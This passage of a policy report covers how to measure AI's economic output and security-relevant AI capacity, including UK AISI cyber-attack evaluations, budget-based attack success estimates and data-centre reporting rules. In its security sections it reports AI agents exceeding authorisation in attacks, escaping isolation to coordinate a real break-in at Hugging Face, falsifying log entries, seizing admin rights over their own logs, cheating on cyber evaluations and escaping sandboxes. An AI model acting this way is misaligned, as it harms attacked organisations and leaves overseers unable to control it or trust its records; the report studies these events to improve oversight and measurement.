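Firms may also lose productivity before they gain it. Goldschlag cites a study of American manufacturers in which labour productivity fell at first after firms adopted AI and grew later. A survey in the first year could therefore show a fall in productivity even if AI raises it later.

Time savings explain only part of the GDP growth forecast from AI. The British Chambers of Commerce has published two scenarios for Britain, based on research by Anthropic, which sells AI. In the moderate scenario, productivity rises by 35% on 4% of work tasks, which is a 1.4% gain overall, but GDP is about 2% higher by the end of 2031. In the high scenario, the same calculation gives 6.8%, but GDP is more than 10% higher. About a third of the predicted growth in each case must come from something else, probably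 extra investment.

### AI in the national accounts

Countries calculate GDP by a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts. The 2025 version classifies AI as a distinct type of software, as Coyle and Poquiz (2025) explain in *Making AI Count*. Software that a firm uses for several years counts as investment, so it adds to GDP in the year the firm buys or builds it. The new rules also treat data as an asset and value it at its production cost.

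Most AI use is recorded differently in the national accounts. A bank that pays for tokens is buying an intermediate input, something it uses up in making its own product, like electricity. Accountants subtract the cost of the tokens from the bank's sales, so the AI's contribution appears only as part of the bank's output. Surveys usually group these purchases with other software services, and Coyle and Poquiz say that statistical agencies don't collect the data needed to separate them.

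Free AI services show up even less in the national accounts, where household consumption includes nothing for them. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 96% of users paid nothing. Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to value free services, such as counting the cost of providing them, asking people in experiments how much money they would accept to give them up, or using the price of the paid version. Using the paid price of $20 a month would add about $92 billion a year worldwide, but it assumes the service is worth that much to people who didn't buy it at that price.

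The ONS found that free software was the most common way for businesses in manufacturing, retail and hospitality to adopt AI. TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (2026) reports that 12.8% of small and medium-sized businesses in one British card company's data pay for AI, while the ONS found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees use it. The two groups aren't identical, but many small firms evidently use AI without paying for it.

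Statistics can also miss output when prices fall. To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. Suppose a firm spends $100 a month on an AI service that finishes 100 tasks one year and 200 the next. The price per task has halved and the service's real output has doubled, but if the index follows only the subscription price, measured output doesn't grow. Statistical offices know how to adjust for improvements in cars because they can list a car's features. The features of AI services are much harder to list, and the services can improve within weeks at the same price.

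In-house models have no market price. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the national accounts value the system at what it cost to build, however much work it does. What AI produces is also hard to value. A film or advertising jingle that a company uses for years counts as an asset, normally valued at its cost or market price. AI can make one for almost nothing, and Coyle and Poquiz see no clear way to value it.

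When an AI service is sold across borders, it is unclear which country produced it. If French customers use an American-owned data centre in Norway, France is importing the service. How much of its value counts in Norwegian GDP and how much in American GDP depends partly on what the Norwegian subsidiary charges its parent company, a price set within a single corporate group. The import may not appear in French trade statistics at all if the AI is part of a software package from a French supplier.

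AI can even lower measured output while making people better off. If a chatbot correctly tells patients that they don't need an appointment, the accounts record fewer appointments. This problem is especially likely with government services because statisticians often value them by what they cost, so a tax office that handles the same cases with half the staff could appear to produce less.

Coyle and Poquiz would first use administrative or transaction records to find out which AI services firms buy. They would separate software development from purchases of copies, which British and EU statistics combine, and use more detailed trade tables to trace AI inputs between countries. They also want to survey workers about which tasks they do, how long each takes and what technology they use. They justify the surveys with the example of the steam engine. Purchase records would have shown more engines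 and more cotton, but not that work had moved from homes into factories.

Their suggestion to use growth in national electricity output as an indicator of AI use is weaker, because in China the electricity use of internet data services has grown far more slowly than the token count. Questions about tasks and time would be far more informative. The ONS plans to develop separate accounts for AI by March 2027, which will test how much of this is practical.

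### What companies publish

AI companies can see what people use their models for in more detail than any survey can. They use software to sort conversations by task, then match the tasks to occupations. Goldschlag summarises three such studies from 2025. Anthropic found that software development and writing made up about half of Claude use, and that 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI found that writing was the most common work task in ChatGPT. Microsoft used conversations with its Copilot chatbot to score how well AI suits each occupation.

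These studies describe conversations, so they don't show whether anyone used the answers. They also infer the user's job from the task, so a teacher who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula may appear in the data as an analyst.

Anthropic also compares countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 2% of the use and 1% of that population scores 2. The score depends on Claude's popularity as well as on how much AI the country uses. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its data can't show how much AI people there use. A country could also fall in one provider's ranking just because its firms had switched to another. In the British card data, Anthropic received 54% of small firms' AI spending and OpenAI 27%, but the card company's chief executive says the balance can flip within a quarter.

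Payment records cover several AI companies at once, but only for one payment company's customers. Ramp found that 48% of the businesses using its service paid for AI in February 2026, when the Census Bureau's figure for all employers was 18%. Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and Goldschlag warns that such data cannot show the national rate without reweighting to match the economy. Payment records are more useful for detecting changes. Ramp's figure rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, and the Census Bureau's old question also showed rapid growth in 2025.

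### Combining surveys with company data

Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. A representative survey is a better source for that share than a payment company's data, even if few firms respond, because the statistical office knows which firms it asked and can correct for some of those that didn't reply. A payment company can't correct for firms that were never its customers.

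Detailed survey data take longer to publish. The Annual Business Survey, which has a sample of 300,000 to 850,000 American firms, collected data in 2023 on AI use in 2020–2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024. They showed that about 6% of firms used AI, but nearly all of that period was before ChatGPT. Another annual survey will cover what firms spent on AI in 2025, but by mid-2026 the Census Bureau had published only that survey's results for 2023. The bureau's two-weekly survey is fast, but it gets too few replies for fine detail. The bureau withholds about 28% of the entries in that survey's state figures to protect confidentiality.

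Most of Goldschlag's 11 recommendations extend data that the government already has. He would put AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year, add occupations to the employment records that states keep for unemployment insurance, and ask AI companies to classify their usage data by a common method. He would also have statistical agencies match AI companies' business customers to official records. That would show how much businesses use AI as well as whether they use it, and a token index like the one Brookings proposes could use the same matched records.

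His proposal to ask firms how many hires and layoffs AI has caused is less promising. As he points out, the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of the firm's other changes. In the Census Bureau's survey, more than 95% of firms said AI had not affected their employment, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

Better-linked data matter most for working out what AI has caused. One study of payroll records found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others. Two studies of job advertisements and career profiles found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release, and another found that working from home predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI exposure did. All these studies had to infer exposure from occupations or job advertisements.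 If the Census Bureau linked its answers on AI use to employment records, as Goldschlag recommends, researchers could follow hiring at firms before and after they adopted AI and compare it with hiring at similar firms that hadn't.

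## AI capacity that matters for security

A government may want to count some uses of AI separately, because a survey of a million businesses won't detect a few hundred agents breaking into a hospital's network.

A kind of AI capacity can be treated as important for security if it could cause or prevent serious harm at scale and could grow faster than statistics on chips, tokens or agents would show. Translating documents doesn't meet the first condition because it can't do enough harm. AI that balances an electricity grid meets the first but not the second, because a regulator would hear about each grid operator that installed it, so its growth would be easy to follow.

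Breaking into computer networks meets both criteria. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026). By May, a newer version of the model was completing it in 6 of 10. That version also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This improvement required no new chips, and a count of tokens or agents would not have shown it.

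AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers chemistry and biology, AI research, and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves to other computers. Each of these plausibly deserves a separate count too.

### What such capacity requires

AI capacity for security depends on a model that is good enough at the task, compute to run it, permission to use the model for that task, and other inputs that vary by task, such as skilled people, targets or a laboratory. The scarcest of these sets the limit. Suppose an intelligence agency has a strong model and enough chips for 5,000 operations a month, but its lawyers can approve only 40 and its staff can supervise only 15. The agency can run only 15 operations a month, and doubling its chips would not raise that number.

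This rule is approximate, because one input can sometimes replace another. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model given 2.5 million tokens per task could handle security tasks that would take an expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could handle tasks that would take an expert about four hours. Extra compute can therefore make up for a weaker model, but only to a point, since older models gained less from it.

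AI can also replace some human skill. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial designed to measure how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. In the trial, 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them with AI tools. If AI helps a lot, a shortage of skilled people will no longer limit many attacks.

Permission can come from the law, the company that provides the model, or a government that restricts access to it. It limits only those who respect it, so a criminal with an open-weight model and a few rented chips doesn't need the developer's consent. Agents also sometimes exceed the permission they have. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

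### Chips without models, and models without chips

If a country had 50,000 H100-equivalents but its own developers made only weak models, its chip count would overstate what it can do. A ranking of its developers would understate it, because the country can download open-weight models from elsewhere. Its limit is the best model with published weights, and that limit can rise overnight without the country spending anything. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier.

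A country that relies on foreign providers can use excellent models without owning chips, but only while it has permission. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on public sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

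According to noze's *Fable 5 redeployed*, Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned only for approved American organisations. A Danish hospital that used Fable 5 to check its software for flaws would have lost access to it for 18 days. For security planning, Denmark should count only the models it could still run after an order cutting off access. In practice, these are mostly open-weight models on machines it can access.

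A firm with a strong unreleased model may have everything it needs for an attack except a target and a lawful reason. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Outsiders knew about the model because Anthropic announced it. Without the announcement, customers' token counts and public benchmarks would not have revealed it, and little more than the law and the company's own rules would have prevented Anthropic from using it for attacks.

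### The UK's tests of cyber attack

AISI runs two kinds of test. One is a suite of about 95 short tasks in which the model must find or exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. The tasks fall into four tiers of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience in security.

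The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

No model could complete the expert-level short tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview, 68.6%, on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

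AISI also converts its short-task results into a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend considerably.

The short tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Measured time horizons also depend heavily on the token limit. AISI puts the time horizon of frontier models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

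The results from "The Last Ones" are easier to interpret, because each attempt either completes the attack or doesn't.

| Model | Result published | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July–August 2026 | 1 |

The Opus 5 figure comes from Anthropic's documentation of the model, quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

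On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The gap was wider on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in browser software. The best models were able to run any code on the target, the most severe outcome, for about 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do (CAISI, 2026). The scores therefore understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker compared with the public versions of the American models.

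Stronger models have appeared since. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos's ability to find flaws improved again in November. Raw success rates need to be read with some care, because AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

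### What a budget buys

Success rates become more useful when combined with cost:

expected successes = budget × success rate ÷ cost per attempt

AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on a cyber range with 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table uses these costs per attempt and a budget of $10,000. The success rates are assumptions. The first two rates match the results of the newer Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, whose costs may be quite different.

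| Hypothetical model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $85 | 60% | 118 | 71 |
| Moderate | $46 | 10% | 217 | 22 |
| Weak and very cheap | $1.19 | 1% | 8,403 | 84 |

The weak model comes out ahead, so ten failed attempts are not enough reason to dismiss a model. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all ten. A tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, which would cost less than $400 at this price. If the true success rate is zero, more attempts will not produce a success.

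Ten attempts don't measure a strong model's success rate precisely either. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, so $10,000 spent on the strong model could buy between 31 and 103 successes.

The success rate also depends on how much the attacker spends on each attempt. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens per attempt. An attacker who split the same $10,000 into attempts of 10 million tokens could make ten times as many attempts but would probably fail every time.

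Seventy-one successes are not 71 victims. If all the attempts are against one company, the attacker needs only one to work, and the relevant formula is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts

At a success rate of 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of getting in, for about $1,000. At 60%, three attempts give a 94% chance, for $255. Both probabilities assume that the attempts are independent and that the company doesn't react to earlier ones.

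Estimates of cost vary as much as estimates of success. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that a complete attack cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500 with Mythos Preview, based on its 3 successes in 10 attempts, and $1,750 to $2,625 with a human expert, and concluded that the expert was the better buy. His estimate implies $870 to $1,050 per attempt, at least ten times AISI's figure for Opus 4.6. But within weeks the model improved enough to reverse the comparison. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which even at Bowley's prices lowers the cost per complete attack to between $1,450 and $1,750, no more than the cheapest expert.

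### Test ranges and defended networks

The main objection to these figures is that AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The ranges have no one watching for intruders and no security software, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The designers also built in a path that an attacker can follow to the end, which a real network may not have. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

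*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents under more realistic conditions, on a set of open test networks. The agents completed a meaningful share of the attacks, including some that required moving from one machine to others. But they often missed hidden ways in, performed differently from one run to the next, and walked into decoys and left warning signs when the network had defences. A success rate from an undefended range probably overstates how well agents would do against a defended network of the same size.

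Real incidents show that agents can also succeed outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also took action against real people and organisations while AISI was comparing two ranges with seven models over 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one developer refused malicious code submitted by an agent, and that AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents during its own security tests.

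These cases show that agents can get into real systems, but they don't provide a success rate, because successful break-ins attract attention and an unknown number of failed attempts went unnoticed. AISI has started to search about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that went unnoticed. Estimating the real success rate would require this kind of search across every large provider.

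### Counting defence

The skills that let a model attack a network also let it find flaws that the software's owners can repair. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in critical software that the makers did not know about or had not fixed. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing with large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. These partners are reviewing and repairing the flaws.

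The number of flaws found is a poor measure of defence, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Repairs are usually limited by a shortage of people. If AI finds 5,000 serious flaws and the maintainers can repair 400 a month, more chips will only add to the backlog.

The time available to repair flaws depends on how soon attackers get an equally good model. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the lag of Chinese and open-weight models at around eight months, and expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. The maintainers in the example would repair 1,600 flaws in four months and 3,200 in eight. A government could track this directly by publishing how many serious flaws are known but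 not repaired, alongside the estimated lag.

### Counting the agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to count agents in a real attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a security test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. An incident report could correctly give any of these numbers, depending on whether it counted the agents launched, those that communicated or those that attacked.

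Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so a count based on them could not have exceeded that number. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched instead for every agent that had used the main message board during the incident, which raised the count about fourfold, to 1,196.

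The investigators then estimated how much their data missed. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts were incomplete, so the data covered only a little over 90% of that activity. A statistical office could do the same with any two records of agents' activity, by sampling one and checking how much of the sample appears in the other.

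Complete logs can still be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages significantly but can't rule it out. A reliable count needs logs that agents cannot access and a timestamp for every action, which these transcripts lacked.

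Reading the logs of an attack also takes AI capacity. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

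OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR considers the company forthcoming and says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the terms were far too restrictive and called for the kind of access American air-accident investigators have. METR also wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months.

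To count agents, investigators would benefit most from the right to decide how transcripts are searched. If a company selects the transcripts, investigators can read every one and still miss agents. In this case, the first selection left out most of the agents.

### Automated AI research

AI that does AI research deserves a separate count because it could speed up progress in every other capability, including hacking. Most of the relevant figures are inside the companies. IFP lists those it wants them to publish:

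- how each company divides its compute between training, other research and serving customers;
- how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- how the number of human researchers and their use of AI are changing;
- how much better the company's internal models are than its public ones.

IFP doesn't supply the figures. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training, which gives an idea of the first figure but doesn't show who designed the experiments.

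A speed-up is the time a piece of research would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Measuring it on single tasks makes it easy to overestimate the speed-up of a whole project. Suppose AI does 60% of a team's work five times as fast and can't help with the rest. A project that took 100 days now takes 52, so the speed-up is 1.9. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 40 days. The remaining human work limits the speed-up, as the scarcest input does elsewhere. In practice, the chips needed for experiments may limit it too.

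Anthropic uses a threshold of this kind. The company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the speed of AI progress, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a set of notes on its June 2026 documentation. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not caused such a doubling. METR's testers thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

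Even the evidence in that document is open to interpretation. According to the jc-aiwiki notes, Mythos 5's capability score is on the long-run trend, while IFP cites the same document as a sign that the Mythos models have set a new, higher trend. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. To tell whether research was speeding up, a government would need the underlying scores, the models' dates and an agreed starting point for the trend.

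IFP's report also gives examples of thresholds that might justify moving resources away from automated research and towards safety work or customer services. It describes them as illustrations rather than proposals, and attaches no numbers:

- models improve by more than a set amount from one version to the next, on tests they have not yet mastered;
- an AI system invents an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption;
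- someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set investment in commercially available equipment;
- a model acting against its developer's intentions causes more than a set amount of harm.

The rate of improvement is the most useful of these to measure because it can give a warning before an AI system breaks a major form of encryption or helps make a weapon. But a company could easily miss the warning if it tested only the models it planned to sell.

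The Hugging Face attack shows why measures of AI capacity have to include unreleased models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. No public benchmark covered it, and it had no customer token use to count. The simplest measure would be to run the same tests on a company's best internal model and its best public one every few months, and report the difference.

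### Influence, biology and military use

Audiences are the scarce input for influence operations. A model can write a million posts cheaply, but people have to see and believe them. AISI has run large experiments on what makes AI persuasive, which the journal *Science* published in December 2025. Such experiments can estimate the effect on each reader. A measure of national capacity would also need the number of people an operation could reach, which depends on its accounts and on how quickly platforms close them.

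In biology, the scarce inputs are often physical. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Token counts are a poor measure of this risk because a few good answers could be enough to help someone make a weapon. IFP argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, since attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how while defenders need factories and equipment. It recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. A government would also learn more about biological capacity from those screening records than from an inventory of chips.

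A model's biological rating at release may also become outdated. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the protection.

A military's AI capacity depends heavily on whether it has permission to use the models, even those made in its own country. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. Analysts therefore cannot assume that the American military can use every American model. Results from real operations are mostly secret, so IFP suggests that the National Security Agency share data with CAISI on how productive AI is in code-breaking. This would show whether public tests predict performance in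 the field.

### How quickly compute can change jobs

All of these uses run on the same general-purpose accelerators. An accelerator used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon can run security agents in the evening, often with the same model. Present use of AI for security can therefore be far below potential use.

Suppose a provider processes a trillion tokens a day and its customers use 0.1% of them for security work. Those billion tokens are enough for ten attempts on AISI's ranges, if each uses the full 100 million tokens that AISI allows. If the provider moved half of its capacity to security work, it could run 5,000 attempts a day with no new chips. Counting only current use would therefore understate the provider's capacity for security work by a factor of 500.

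METR's investigation shows how fast an allocation can grow. OpenAI first let the three investigators use up to 40 million tokens a minute to read transcripts, and had raised the limit to 400 million by their last visit, less than three weeks later. If OpenAI counts tokens as AISI does, the higher limit would cover four range attempts a minute, or 5,760 a day.

A change of use can take time because the operator needs a copy of the right model, staff who know how to run the agents, and a way out of its contracts with existing customers. It can happen quickly if the owner is willing, as it did when Anthropic took over the whole of Colossus 1.

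Outsiders may not notice if a data centre switches from customer service to hacking. Both are inference, so the site's chip count, power use and even total tokens could stay about the same. IFP explains that training and inference leave different patterns in a data centre's power use, so meters might reveal a switch between those two unless the operator disguised it.

A government should therefore report potential use alongside present use, specifying the model and the period of notice. For the provider above, the entry would be ten attempts a day now and up to 5,000 a day at one day's notice, or fewer if staff, permission or targets would limit it first.

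## Getting the data: legal powers, company resistance and hidden use

An AI provider knows how many tokens it processes, for which customers and on which chips. A government that wants those figures can ask the company for them, order it to hand them over, or get part of the record from a third party, such as the electricity supplier or the customs service. Companies can ignore a request and fight an order in court. An electricity supplier has less reason to withhold data, but it knows only how much electricity it delivers. The United States has tried or planned all three approaches since 2024, mostly to find out how much power data centres use.

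### The American energy surveys

In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, used emergency authority to start a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses of computers much like AI data centres. Two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. The agency agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and start again through the slower, ordinary process, in which an agency publishes its plan, takes comments for 60 days and then needs approval from the White House budget office.

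The EIA still has the legal power to demand data after the lawsuit. In a letter that Senator Warren's office published in March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pointed out that a 1974 law lets the agency demand it from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

The EIA next launched three voluntary pilots on 25 March 2026, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one of its data centres there. If the companies chose which ones to report on, they may have chosen their most efficient.

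In a letter to Warren on 9 April, the EIA (2026) listed the topics: annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, type of data centre, year of construction, floor area, servers, cooling, and the ratio of total power to IT power. To save companies time, each site would get only some of the questions. A second round would cover at least three more states, and both rounds were due to finish by the end of September. By late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results.

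The national survey, Form EIA-872, appeared as a proposal in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 27 November 2026. It would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that a site can be a whole building, a clearly separate part of one, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling.

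The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. At the notice's rate of $94.94 an hour, the total cost is $1.16 million, or $827 per respondent, which is about 3% of the 2024 price of one H100. The first survey would run in 2027 and ask about 2026, and the EIA would publish only aggregate results. Comments close on 26 January 2027.

According to Voltgrid News, the notice does not include the questions or state whether companies would have to answer them. The EIA did say in its April letter that it planned a mandatory survey. The survey needs to be mandatory because a few refusals could leave out a large share of electricity consumption. Suppose the 100 largest of the 1,400 sites each use the same amount of electricity and together use 80% of the total. If 20 of them refused and every other site responded, the response rate would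 be 98.6%, but the survey would miss 16% of consumption.

### Asking the electricity suppliers

The EIA will soon have a second source. The President signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Before the House vote, Edwards (2026) explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the bill would require utilities to report their sales to data centres separately. Utilities' existing returns generally group customers only as residential, commercial, industrial or transport. According to 商傳媒, the EIA will make the change on Form 861, which utilities already file. Federal regulators have also approved a rule under which utilities in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States, report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads.

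Utilities are a convenient source of electricity data because they have meters and no AI secrets to protect. But they can't measure electricity that customers generate themselves. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 ran on its own turbines in mid-2026, so a return based on utility sales would have left out one of the world's largest AI sites. Form EIA-872 could include the site if the EIA keeps the pilots' question about on-site generation.

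The two forms may also define a data centre differently. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a commentary on the Senate bill, explains that the bill's reporting rule excludes computing equipment that is ancillary to a facility with another main purpose. A bank with a 2 MW server hall in its headquarters might therefore have to file Form EIA-872 but not be counted in its utility's figure for data centres. The bill's rules on who pays for the grid use two other definitions, one with no minimum size and one starting at 20 MW. To compare the two forms, statisticians will need a list of the sites each one covers.

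### What electricity reveals about AI

For example, a data centre designed for 100 MW of IT equipment might report using 683 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of 78 MW. If cooling and other overhead make total power 1.3 times IT power, the IT equipment draws 60 MW on average, or 60% of its designed capacity. OpenAI averaged 1.09 kW per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, 60 MW is enough for about 55,000 H100-equivalents.

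So a government could use the survey to get a fair idea of where large computing sites are, how fast they are growing and how much room they have left. It could not use the survey to confirm that the 55,000 H100-equivalents exist, because the bill's reporting rule puts AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining in one category, and a hall full of mining machines can also draw 60 MW. Adding questions about the number and type of accelerators to Form EIA-872 would largely solve this problem. The pilots' questions about servers suggest that the EIA has at least considered something similar.

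A site's electricity use doesn't show how many queries it answers, even if it does nothing else. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group that wants compulsory reporting, notes that estimates of the energy for one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. At 60 MW, the site could be answering anywhere from 480 million to 6 billion queries a day. An annual electricity total also doesn't show whether a site trained a model for part of the year and served customers for the rest.

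### China, Europe and Britain

Companies that receive China's national data survey must report their computing power in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) and the share of their servers that are AI servers. Chinese statistics law obliges them to answer truthfully. Both questions are better for measuring AI than a question about megawatts.

The share of servers is easy to misread, though. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary servers that each do 10 TFLOPS, and 100 AI servers that each have eight H100s and do about 8,000 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. AI servers make up 10% of its machines but 99% of its computing power. The answer in TFLOPS is reliable only if the form clearly states which numerical precision to use.

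Like the United States, the European Union used energy law to collect data, but it set a lower threshold and made reporting compulsory from the start. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power have had to report annually on their energy and water use, the heat they reuse and their share of renewable energy. Sites used for defence are exempt, and operators do not have to list their accelerators. In the first round, well under half of the data centres above the threshold reported. A legal duty evidently isn't enough to make operators report if they don't know about it or expect no penalty, and the EU leaves penalties to its member states.

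Britain has relied on voluntary disclosure, asking companies for data in June 2026. A voluntary request is quick and nobody can sue to stop it, but the companies that answer are likely to be those with the least to hide, and statisticians cannot correct for that.

### The American rule on clusters and training runs

For a little over a year, the United States had a reporting rule specifically for AI. President Biden imposed it in an executive order of October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had fast internal connections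 and could perform 10^20 operations per second.

The order did not specify the precision of those operations. The threshold is 50,000 chips at the H100's 8-bit speed and 100,000 at its 16-bit speed, so a company with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was above or below the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 35% of its 16-bit speed would need about 33 days to complete a reportable training run.

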